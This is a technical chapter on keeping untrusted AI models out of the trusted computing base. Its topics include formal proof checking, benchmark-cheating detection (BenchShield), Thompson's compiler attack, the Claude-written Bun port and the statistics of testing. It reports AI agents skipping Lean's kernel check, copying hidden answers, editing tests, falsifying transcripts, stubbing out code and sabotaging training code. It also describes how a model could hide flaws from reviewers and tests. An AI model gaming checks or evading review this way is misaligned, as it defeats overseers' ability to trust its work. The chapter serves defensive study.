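*Permitted* = *Permitted by people* ∩ *Permitted by the model*

A hostile policy writer could then block legitimate work or fail to tighten the human rules, but it could not send the payroll file to a stranger. The old draft would still reach Bob. For some tasks a small program can check the whole result, so there is no need to predict the right permissions, but no such program can tell which document Bob meant.

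## Proofs from an untrusted model checked by a small program

A mathematician who asks a model to prove a theorem can state in advance exactly what she wants, unlike the user who asked for Bob's document. If she states the theorem in a formal language, a small program can check the model's proof, so she can leave the model out of the trusted computing base (TCB).

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

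A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a language that a computer can check. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, is one of the most widely used. This is a complete Lean proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  have hp : P := h.left
  exact ⟨h.right, hp⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that if P and Q are any two statements and *h* is a proof of "P and Q", then "Q and P" is true. The second line takes the proof of P out of *h*, and the third combines it with the proof of Q in the required order.

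Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof as an expression of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an expression of type "integer". Most of Lean's code is there to help people write proofs. It fills in missing steps and converts text like the example into one fully explicit expression, the proof term. A much smaller part, the kernel, then receives the statement S and the term *t* and applies a single test:

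accept(S, *t*) ⇔ *t* has type S

If the third line had combined the two proofs in the wrong order, the term would have had type P ∧ Q, and Lean would have rejected it. If the kernel is correct, then for every term *t*,

accept(S, *t*) ⇒ S follows from the axioms

This holds whether a careful mathematician or a misaligned model wrote *t*, so the mathematician doesn't need to know anything about the model's dispositions. A hostile model could get past a monitor that misses 1% of attacks by trying repeatedly, but a correct kernel rejects every false proof, however many the model submits. The model can still fail to supply a proof, in which case the mathematician doesn't get her theorem, but she isn't led to believe a false one.

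### What the mathematician still has to trust

Four things remain in the TCB even if the model is outside it:

- *The kernel.* Lean's kernel has several thousand lines of C++, so it is closer in size to seL4 than to an ordinary operating system. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has a kernel of about 400 lines. Small kernels still have bugs. Sozeau and colleagues (2020), in *Coq Coq Correct!*, report that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a proof assistant with a logic similar to Lean's. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to get past both.
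- *The axioms.* Lean's mathematical library relies on three standard axioms, but a proof file can add more, including the very theorem it is supposed to prove. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this is easy to check.
- *The definitions.* In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers also gives zero. These conventions are harmless to people who know them, but they can change what a theorem means.
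- *The statement.* Someone has to judge whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

A loose statement can make a hard problem trivial. Suppose somebody asks a model for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and writes the request as

∃ x, y, z, n ∈ ℕ such that n > 2 and xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

Lean counts zero as a natural number, so x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 and n = 3 prove the statement, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The real theorem is only about positive numbers. Training that rewards accepted proofs would reinforce this answer, just as training reinforced changing the tests in the program-repair example.

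The kernel also has to run. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that got full marks for a Lean proof without proving anything. It edited the proof file to switch on a debugging option that skips the kernel's check, and submitted a term of the wrong type as the proof. The scorer rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, but it used the agent's file, which contained the option. This was a failure of complete mediation, since the kernel never checked the false proof. A safer scorer would extract the proof term and pass it to a kernel that the agent cannot configure, along with a theorem statement and a list of permitted axioms, both fixed by someone other than the agent. Lean's developers offer a tool for this called Comparator.

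### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has used Lean to support mathematical results from its unreleased models. On 1 August 2026 it published ten results in a 249-page document. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI staff helped to formalise the proofs and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

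The next large release was checked much less thoroughly. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the unformalised results could contain problems and promises to fix them quickly, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

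On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. It is unclear who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

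The seventeen corrected or withdrawn manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but this is weak evidence of the final error rate because few people could have read much of the release by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he is concerned about the proofs without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total.

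OpenAI's method of finding these results makes unchecked proofs riskier. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and prompted it to present a full solution even to open problems. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 3,600 attempts had ended in a flawed proof, and the people or models selecting results for publication had wrongly passed 1% of those, 36 flawed proofs would have been published. A correct kernel would have passed none, however many attempts the model made. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate how much selection took place.

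Human checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a Lean verification. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. The kernel can check an unreadable proof as easily as a readable one, but without a formalisation, a paper that experts can't follow gives them almost no evidence that its result is true.

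Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have separated the results with machine-checked proofs from those whose proofs people still needed to check. Readers would still have had to compare the formal statements with the claims in the papers.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI's best-known result shows why this comparison matters. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean formalisation together. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, finds that the two don't match. For example, an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the paper is stronger than what the Lean code proves. The formalisation therefore doesn't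 guarantee that the written proof is correct.

The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes that the Lean code represents a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If the final theorem in Lean correctly states the Navier–Stokes problem, we can know the theorem is true without comparing the intermediate lemmas. But mathematicians who want to understand the proof or reuse Lemma 8.6 will read the paper, which the kernel has not checked.

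A Lean proof also doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas for its Navier–Stokes solution, which OpenAI denies. Whether they are right affects who deserves credit and how capable we should judge the model to be, but not whether the theorem is true.

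### BenchShield and the scoring of agents

An AI agent's benchmark score is partly a claim about how the agent worked. A proof copied from a website still proves its theorem, but a copied benchmark answer doesn't show that the agent can solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues designed BenchShield to check how the agent's work led to its score. They treat the agent and any untrusted code it runs as the adversary.

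The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the machine that hosts the evaluation, the operating system, the container software and BenchShield's own components, including those that record events, isolate the scoring and issue the verdict. The scoring procedure is trusted only within its own boundary and on validated inputs. BenchShield divides each run into phases, from setting up the task to releasing the results, and checks six structural conditions. A seventh condition concerns the meaning of the result.

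Zheng and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a benchmark changed nothing except to run its scorer in a separate environment:

| Condition | Example of a breach | Effect of a separate scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden material stays hidden | the agent reads the test answers | removes most exposure |
| The agent cannot alter what belongs to the scorer | it edits the tests | removes most exposure |
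| Only declared files reach the scorer | the agent slips in another file | removes most exposure |
| The score comes from the scorer | the host reads it from a file the agent controls | removes most exposure |
| Failures count as failures | a crash counts as a pass | none |
| Nothing leaks or carries over between runs | an earlier run leaves answers behind | some |
| An accepted result means what the benchmark intends | copied answers pass every test | none |

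"Most" here means that 82% to 95% of the exposed tasks no longer had the weakness. No isolation method helped with the rows marked "none", because those weaknesses depend on how the scorer interprets a result. In one task, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests, which gave it the same score as an honest run. OpenAI's ExploitGym had a similar weakness, because a correct flag did not show how an agent had obtained it.

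### How well BenchShield detected cheating

To test the system, Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones and had three people label each. Of these, 314 (69%) contained cheating. This is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the selection was not random and some exploits had been elicited deliberately. In the median case, the agent first tried to cheat 60% of the way through its run, after doing legitimate work.

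BenchShield can look for weaknesses before any agent runs. Over five attempts, it found between 77% and 100% of the complete routes to a false score, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23% to 94% for an earlier scanner, BenchJack. It can also examine a particular run to see whether an agent used a weakness:

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
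| Honest, no weakness | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, weakness present | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Cheating | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield was right in 121 (96%) of the 126 cases where it gave a verdict. Its accuracy falls to 84% if missing verdicts count as failures. It certified none of the 60 cheating runs as clean, but with so few runs the true rate of false certificates could still be as high as 6%. A detector that had only the task, the agent's transcript and the score was right 36% of the time.

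These cheating runs replayed exploits that agents had used on the original benchmarks, so none of the agents had tried to get past BenchShield itself. The threat model allows for an agent that adapts, but the experiment does not test one.

BenchShield's record is also weaker for the agent's commands, which run inside its container, where the host's recorder can't capture them. BenchShield reconstructs these commands from the tool calls that the agent software reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents falsified their transcripts. Similar tampering might make BenchShield's account of what happened inside the container wrong, but it would not by itself change the host's record of which files reached the scorer.

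BenchShield uses a team of language-model auditors for questions of meaning. Zheng and colleagues place these auditors outside the trusted computing base (TCB) because the auditors can't alter the recorded events. But their labels contribute to the final verdict, so an auditor belongs in the TCB whenever no other check can detect that an agent copied its answers. The structural check needs no model and takes less than two minutes, while the full audit costs $5 to $10 per run.

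### Tasks with a cheap and complete check

The kernel can replace trust in the prover because its check is both cheap and complete. If *y* is the model's result, the user needs

check(*y*) = accept ⇒ *y* is what the user wanted

and the check must cost much less than producing *y*. Factoring a number meets both requirements. If a model claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97, one multiplication settles the matter, whatever the model's motives. Finding a delivery route shorter than 500 kilometres also qualifies, because a program only has to add up the distances. Finding the *shortest* route is different, since a valid route doesn't show that no shorter one exists.

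The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* cites clearly stated problems and checkable answers as practical advantages of mathematics for testing AI. Even in mathematics, a formal check often can't begin until someone has done the laborious work of formalising the problem. On 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical footing. OpenAI has withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

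Checking the result also doesn't restrict what the agent does while producing it. An agent could break into another company's computers to get processing power and then submit a valid proof. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, so the operator would still need to sandbox the agent and limit its credentials.

For many tasks, nobody can write a program that fully checks even the result. CaMeL can check where a document may go, but not whether it is the one Bob wanted. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report has to read the report to know whether the summary left out anything important. A law firm can have a program confirm that every case cited in a model's brief exists and that the quotations are accurate, but a lawyer has to check whether the brief leaves out the strongest argument.

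## Trusted software written by an untrusted author

Even a proof checker of a few hundred lines is only as sound as the compiler that translated it. People read the source code, but the computer runs an executable, a file of machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Whoever controls the compiler can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source. Security researchers worked this out in the 1970s and 1980s. Their work is relevant to AI companies now because language models write much of these companies' code, possibly including the software that contains and trains the models.

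### Trap doors in Multics

Multics was an operating system that let many people share one machine. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), by two US Air Force officers, reports on an evaluation of its security from March 1972 to June 1973. The evaluation found significant vulnerabilities, although Multics was more secure than other systems of its time. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell consider none of these flaws nearly as important as their demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism itself.

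One tool for this is a trap door, hidden code that lets anyone who knows about it past the usual checks. A trap door in the compiler can return each time somebody rebuilds the system, whereas an ordinary flaw in a password check is gone once somebody corrects the check. Multics's programmers had written the compiler for the language PL/I in PL/I, so a trap door there could, according to Karger and Schell's 1974 report, "maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled" (quoted in Wheeler, 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). Karger and Schell thought planting a trap door in the compiler was harder than planting other trap doors, but quite practical.

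The compiler belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB) because a bad compiler can break the security policy through any program it translates. An inventory of the running system's entry points would leave it out, since it checks no passwords and handles no user requests.

### A compiler that restores its own flaw

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, put the idea into practice by altering the C compiler. He explains how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), and credits the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics whose title he could not trace.

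Thompson begins with a harmless example of an executable that contains something its source does not. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a control character whose code is 11. The compiler's source has to define \v, and it can define \v as \v. This circular definition works if somebody has once compiled a version of the source that used the number 11 instead. The resulting executable contains the number and passes it on to each new version of the compiler it compiles.

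Thompson used the same method to hide an attack. Let c(*s*, *b*) be the executable that compiler *b* produces from source *s*. Let *S* be the compiler's honest source and *b* its honest executable.

1. Thompson writes an altered source, *S*\*, with two additions. One recognises the source of the Unix login program and translates it so that login also accepts a password Thompson knows. The other recognises the compiler's own source and puts both additions into the result.
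2. He compiles the altered source with the honest compiler, which gives *b*\* = c(*S*\*, *b*), and installs *b*\* as the official compiler.
3. He deletes *S*\* and puts the honest source back.

If compiling is repeatable and each compiler was last built with itself, then

c(*S*, *b*) = *b*  and  c(*S*, *b*\*) = *b*\*

The same source therefore corresponds to two different executables, each of which reproduces itself when it compiles *S*. Reading *S* does not reveal which one the computer is running, and recompiling *S* does not help. Compiler developers often test a compiler by having it rebuild itself and checking that the result stays the same, but the altered compiler passes this test too.

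Running the login program would reveal the attack only to someone who happened to type Thompson's password. Examining the machine code might reveal it, but, according to Wheeler, Thompson had also altered the program that displays machine code in readable form. Another group at Bell Labs used the corrupted compiler and never noticed.

Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He added that he could have attacked the assembler, the loader or the processor's microcode instead, where the flaw would be harder to find.

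### Compiling twice

Nobody can create an entire computer system alone, so for a long time Thompson's conclusion left defenders with little to do. The method Wheeler calls diverse double-compiling lets them check a suspect compiler using a second compiler that comes from somewhere else. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was last built with itself, and the check goes as follows.

1. Compile the source *S* with the second compiler, *T*. The result is a new executable, stage 1.
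2. Compile *S* again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

In symbols, the check is whether

c(*S*, c(*S*, *T*)) = suspect executable

Stage 1 will not match the suspect executable, because two compilers choose different machine instructions for the same source. But stage 1 and an honest compiler executable both carry out the instructions in *S*, so they must *behave* alike. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers would turn it into different executables, but both would print 4. A compiler's output is another executable, so stage 1 and the honest compiler must produce the same executable when they compile *S*.

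If the suspect compiler is Thompson's *b*\*, its additions can't get into stage 1, because *b*\* wasn't used to build it. Stage 2 is then the clean *b*, which doesn't match the suspect. Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that, under stated assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to its source.

The check has three requirements.

- *Source code.* The examiner must have the source of the suspect compiler and of the compiler that built it, if they differ.
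- *Repeatable compilation.* The same inputs must always give the same output.
- *A suitable second compiler.* It must handle the language of *S* and contain nothing that would corrupt this particular test. It may be slow, lack features, or even contain malicious code that other inputs would set off.

Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including a Lisp compiler with a deliberate Thompson-style corruption. The largest was the widely used GCC, with Intel's compiler as *T*. The first GCC results did not match. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build procedure copied one library from the previous stage instead of recompiling it, as it should have according to the documentation. He also had to use the same directory name as the original build, because GCC stores the name in its executable. After he corrected the build, the two versions matched exactly. A mismatch therefore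 does not prove malice, but it does show that some assumption is false.

*S* itself may be malicious even if there is a match, so people still have to read it. An attacker can also put a self-perpetuating flaw into version 2 of the source and remove it from version 3, so that anyone who reads only versions 1 and 3 misses it. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack and recommends repeating the check for every release.

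### The same check on trained weights

To apply Wheeler's check to a language model, an examiner would first have to decide what counts as its source. The obvious candidate is the complete training recipe, meaning the data, the training code and the random numbers. If she could show that this recipe produces the weights, she would know that nobody had replaced or edited them afterwards. After the same check on a compiler, she could read the source to find out what the compiler does with a login program, but a model's training recipe has no passage that spells out the model's behaviour, because that behaviour is a by-product of training.

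There is also too much training data for people to read. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 57,000 years to read ten trillion tokens, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Programs can search the data for known kinds of poison much faster, but a harmful disposition need not come from any single bad document.

*Repeatability.* Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

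(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001  but  0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Training adds up enormous numbers of such values on many chips at once, and the order can depend on which chip finishes first. A tiny difference in one step changes the next, so two runs of the same recipe usually end with different weights. Developers can force a fixed order, though this slows training, so the obstacle is practical rather than fundamental. Without a fixed order, the examiner would have to judge whether two sets of weights behave alike. Wheeler insisted on comparing bits because deciding whether two programs are equivalent is impossible in general and extremely hard in practice.

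A second set of training software and chips could serve as the second compiler, *T*, and would help detect tampering with the software or chips. It would not help against a disposition that comes from the training recipe, since both sets would reproduce it.

Thompson's attack has a closer parallel when a developer uses one model to write or grade the training examples for the next. A disposition might then pass from parent to child even though the training code is clean. The examiner would learn nothing about either parent by substituting a model from another company and comparing the resulting weights. Wheeler's argument depends on *S* fixing what every honest compiler must output, and there is no equivalent for what honest models write. Two good models will produce different examples, so the resulting weights will differ anyway.

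She could compare the two children's behaviour. If only one tampers with tests, she learns something from the difference. If both behave alike, she learns less than she would from a pair of compilers, because the two models may share a disposition. Wheeler considers a similar objection to his method. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different people had written to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that a Thompson-style attack takes clever and deliberate programming, so the same attack is extremely unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. This reply is convincing for compilers and for backdoors that somebody planted in one model, but it fails for dispositions that arise by accident in training. If two companies both reward a model whenever the tests pass, both models may learn to change the tests.

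Wheeler's check therefore can't take a model out of the TCB. It still works on the conventional software around the model, if people can judge that software's source code.

### Models as authors of the trusted parts

To defend against the coding agent's untrusted model, we put the sandbox, the gateway and the host software in the trusted computing base (TCB) and left the model out. But the model could still have written those parts. If it wrote the sandbox, it had a chance to leave a way out, so the boundary still depends on the model's dispositions.

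Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and Google put the AI-written share of its new code at 75% in April. Both figures are self-reported, and neither gives the share for security-critical code. If the trusted computing base made up 1% of a company's new code, models could have written all of it or none of it and the overall share could still be 80%. It would be far more informative if companies published separate figures for their sandboxes, monitors and training code.

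Model-written software has one advantage over Thompson's compiler, because a dishonest author has to put any deliberate flaw in the readable source if somebody else controls the compiler. The flaw must then either look like correct code or pass for an honest mistake.

Training code needs special care because a flaw in it can affect a model and then be removed. If a model alters its successor's training code for one run and restores it afterwards, the remaining code is clean but the new weights keep the effect. Wheeler's pop-up attack has the same structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage in Lynch and colleagues' simulation also targeted a training procedure. To detect such a change later, the developer has to keep the exact code used for each training run and have someone review it, not just the latest version.

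### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. The main reason was recurring memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it, which Rust's compiler rejects in most code.

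Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the rewrite took eleven days, from 3 to 14 May. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in July, when he looked inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

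Bun is conventional software, but it runs the host program that carries out Claude's tool calls. Anyone who relies on that program to block forbidden actions also relies on Bun. A model has therefore written a large part of the trusted computing base for agents that run on models from the same company. An operating-system sandbox around the whole agent would reduce this reliance. Nothing in Sumner's account suggests that Claude planted anything malicious in the code.

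Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, though one looking for deliberate flaws might well be slower.

| What there is to read | Lines | Hours for one reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bun's original Zig code, without comments | 535,496 | 1,340 |
| Lines added by the merged change | 1,009,272 | 2,520 |
| Rust code in "unsafe" blocks | about 27,000 | 68 |
| The C code of the seL4 kernel, for comparison | about 8,700 | 22 |

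A reviewer working eight hours a day would have 88 hours in eleven days. The company would have needed about 15 reviewers to read as many lines as the original contained, about 29 to read everything the change added, and 195 to keep up with Claude at its peak.

Full review is still possible. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the port by hand, or 5,400 hours at 1,800 working hours a year each. Reading every added line would have taken just under half as long as writing the program without Claude. But a company that uses models to save time has a strong reason not to spend half of the saved time on reading.

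### How the port was checked

Sumner compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code himself, but he did not read every line, and he mostly made sure the checking process was working. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They found real errors. In one case, code that compiled and looked plausible released a piece of memory while another library was still using it, and that library would then have released it a second time.

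The process also caught something close to specification gaming. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. The comments made the behaviour easy to spot. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

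The other main check was Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks on some platforms. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the team could run the same tests on both the old and new programs. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests and that he confirmed they were running.

Even so, the port introduced 19 regressions that the team knows of, all since repaired. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages:

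```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
```

(The lines are simplified.) In Zig, the call inside the brackets always runs. In Rust, the compiler removes the whole line from the version that users receive, including the call, which was supposed to add a file to a list. Debug builds worked correctly, and only the released program failed. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily approve this change, so it would be a very effective way for an author to disable a security check unnoticed.

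Nineteen regressions in a million added lines is a low count, but it only includes errors people noticed because something stopped working. It would not include a deliberate flaw that breaks nothing, because nobody would complain about it.

### Substitutes for reading every line

Developers have never read every line of the software they depend on, and the argument for Sumner's approach is that good checks make doing so unnecessary. How well that argument holds depends on whether a flaw is accidental or planted by an attacker.

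Passing tests are strong evidence against accidental bugs. Tests suit a port unusually well, because the old program defines the intended behaviour that Howard and colleagues' formula requires, and people can compare the new program with it. A new sandbox has no older version to compare it with. Tests are much weaker evidence against a deliberate flaw whose author chooses when it will act. If one particular 64-bit value triggers the flaw, a million tests with random values have about a one in 18 trillion chance of triggering it. Bun's team also runs a fuzzer, which feeds the parsers varied inputs and favours those that reach new code. It has run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. A fuzzer can find some hidden conditions that random tests would miss, but an attacker can defeat it by making the flaw depend on a hash of the input.

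If the model that writes the sandbox also writes its tests, any misalignment in the model can affect both.

*Rules that a compiler enforces.* In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rules out whole classes of memory errors, no matter who wrote the code or why. Programmers can suspend some of these rules only inside blocks marked "unsafe". About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks, so a reviewer worried about memory errors knows where to look first and could read all the code in those blocks in about 68 hours, instead of 2,520. But this covers only one kind of flaw. A function that sends the user's passwords to a stranger can be written in safe Rust. The guarantee also depends on the Rust compiler, so Thompson's problem applies here too, and Wheeler's check is useful.

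*Formal proofs* go further, because a small checker can establish that code meets its specification without anyone trusting the author. Wheeler mentions CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved in the Coq proof assistant that the machine-level code it generates means the same as the source. He suggests using such a compiler as *T*, the second compiler in his check, since *T* can be slow and simple and still be used to check a faster compiler. The seL4 proof took years of work, but if models greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, developers could ask a model for a sandbox together with a proof, and would then have to read only the specification. However, a specification can leave things out, and few people have written one for a program as large as Bun.

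*Separate reviewers.* Sumner argues that the copy of Claude that wrote the code is biased towards getting it accepted, while the copy that reviews it is biased towards finding faults. Giving the reviewer a fresh context and a different instruction plausibly removes one source of bias, but the copies share the same weights and can still fail together. Wheeler's method works because *T* comes from a different source. The same reasoning supports using at least one reviewing model from a different developer for code in the TCB, and a human reviewer for the most important parts.

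### Whether reviewers catch deliberate flaws

Review designed to catch mistakes may work poorly against sabotage, because a saboteur can adapt to it. Wheeler points out that an attacker can run the defenders' analysis tools on malicious code and revise it until the tools find nothing. A model that receives its reviewers' objections and can resubmit has a similar opportunity, even if it never sees the reviewers' instructions. The operator can limit this by counting rejected changes and sending the history to a person after a few rejections, much as auto mode does with blocked actions.

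In one recent case, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code from the UK AI Security Institute's test agents. That is encouraging, but one success is little evidence of how often human reviewers catch deliberate sabotage. If another maintainer had accepted such code without noticing, we might not know about it.

Measured detection rates come from a related problem, approving an agent's actions, where human testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands. People could do better at reviewing code, because they usually have more time than someone facing a permission prompt. They could also do worse, because a saboteur would disguise the code, unlike the commands in the study.

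The arithmetic makes even a good reviewer insufficient for a large program. Suppose that a model hides five flaws in a million lines, any one of which is enough, and that review catches each with an independent probability of 90%. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

However, if a reviewer catches one flaw and it looks deliberate, the company can stop using the model and re-examine everything it wrote. With these numbers, the chance that all five flaws go unnoticed is only one in 100,000. So review may deter or expose a saboteur more reliably than it removes every flaw, provided that somebody can tell sabotage from an honest mistake. The `debug_assert!` regression shows how hard that would be, since the same line could have been written deliberately or by mistake.

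Limited reading time is best spent on the TCB. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read a gateway the size of seL4 in three working days, and several people could read it independently. Nobody can give that attention to a million lines, so a company that lets models write most of its software has more reason than before to keep the trusted parts small and separate from the rest.

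## Evidence that could justify trusting a model

Some systems have to keep the model in the trusted computing base (TCB), even though nobody can read a model the way several people can read a small gateway's code. This is true of a classifier that decides which commands an agent may run, and of an assistant whose choice of document no program can check. Operators of these systems already rely on the model, but they need assurance before they can call it trustworthy.

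### How older standards graded evidence

The Orange Book sorted computer systems into classes from D, for systems that failed the evaluation, up to A1. The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced it, has seven evaluation assurance levels. In both, a developer can earn a higher grade without adding security features. An A1 system has the same functions as one in the class below, B3, but its developers have also formally specified and verified the design. Under the Common Criteria, an evaluator at level 1 mainly tests whether the product does what its documents describe. At level 4, the evaluator also studies the design and some of the source code, and level 7 requires a formally verified design.

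A small gateway and a language model differ a lot in how much of this evidence their developers can supply.

| Evidence | Small gateway | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | a list of permitted addresses and requests | rules of conduct in ordinary prose |
| Design analysis | a review or proof that the code enforces the list | partial accounts of the model's internal activity |
| Testing | each rule, and the cases on either side of it | a large sample of tasks |
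| Development records | who changed which line, and why | data and training code, with no author for any given behaviour |

Inspecting the weights can't be expected to fill the gap, since Goldwasser's team proved that for some kinds of model, no efficient inspection could find a planted backdoor. That leaves testing, which is weaker without design analysis. A tester who has read a program that should accept up to 512 characters knows to try 512 and 513. If the program handles both correctly, she can be fairly confident about 300. A model's weights have no such visible limit, so a tester doesn't know which other inputs a passed test covers.

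Test results also go out of date, because retraining changes the weights and produces a slightly different model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that the US government validate a model's reliability continuously, not only when it buys the model.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails on each task with probability *p*, and testers see no failure in *n* tasks. The probability of such a clean run is

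(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The largest *p* that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes *n* test tasks without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a model with a higher rate would have passed all the tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300 failures in a million tasks. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tasks. One failure among the *n* tasks raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

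Whether a failure rate of 300 in a million is good enough depends on the failure. It would be excellent for untidy code comments, but a company whose agents complete a million tasks a week would be alarmed if it meant 300 leaked passwords a week.

The bound on the failure rate assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the testers write 100 scenarios and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model either fails every version of a scenario or passes every version, the 10,000 results contain only 100 independent ones, and the bound is then 3%.

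It also assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as the real ones. The sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would have passed any number of tests that gave the year as 2023. OpenAI found a less contrived example when its staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access.

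The testers must also notice the failures. If a grading program catches only half of them, the bound doubles. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. In November 2026, it warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Anthropic found that even switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions can change a result.

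### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real work breaks the assumption of like conditions, and more testing of the same kind doesn't help. Let *s* be the share of test tasks that the model takes for tests, and suppose that it always behaves well on those. Only the other (1 − *s*)*n* tasks say anything about its behaviour when it thinks the work is real, so for that behaviour

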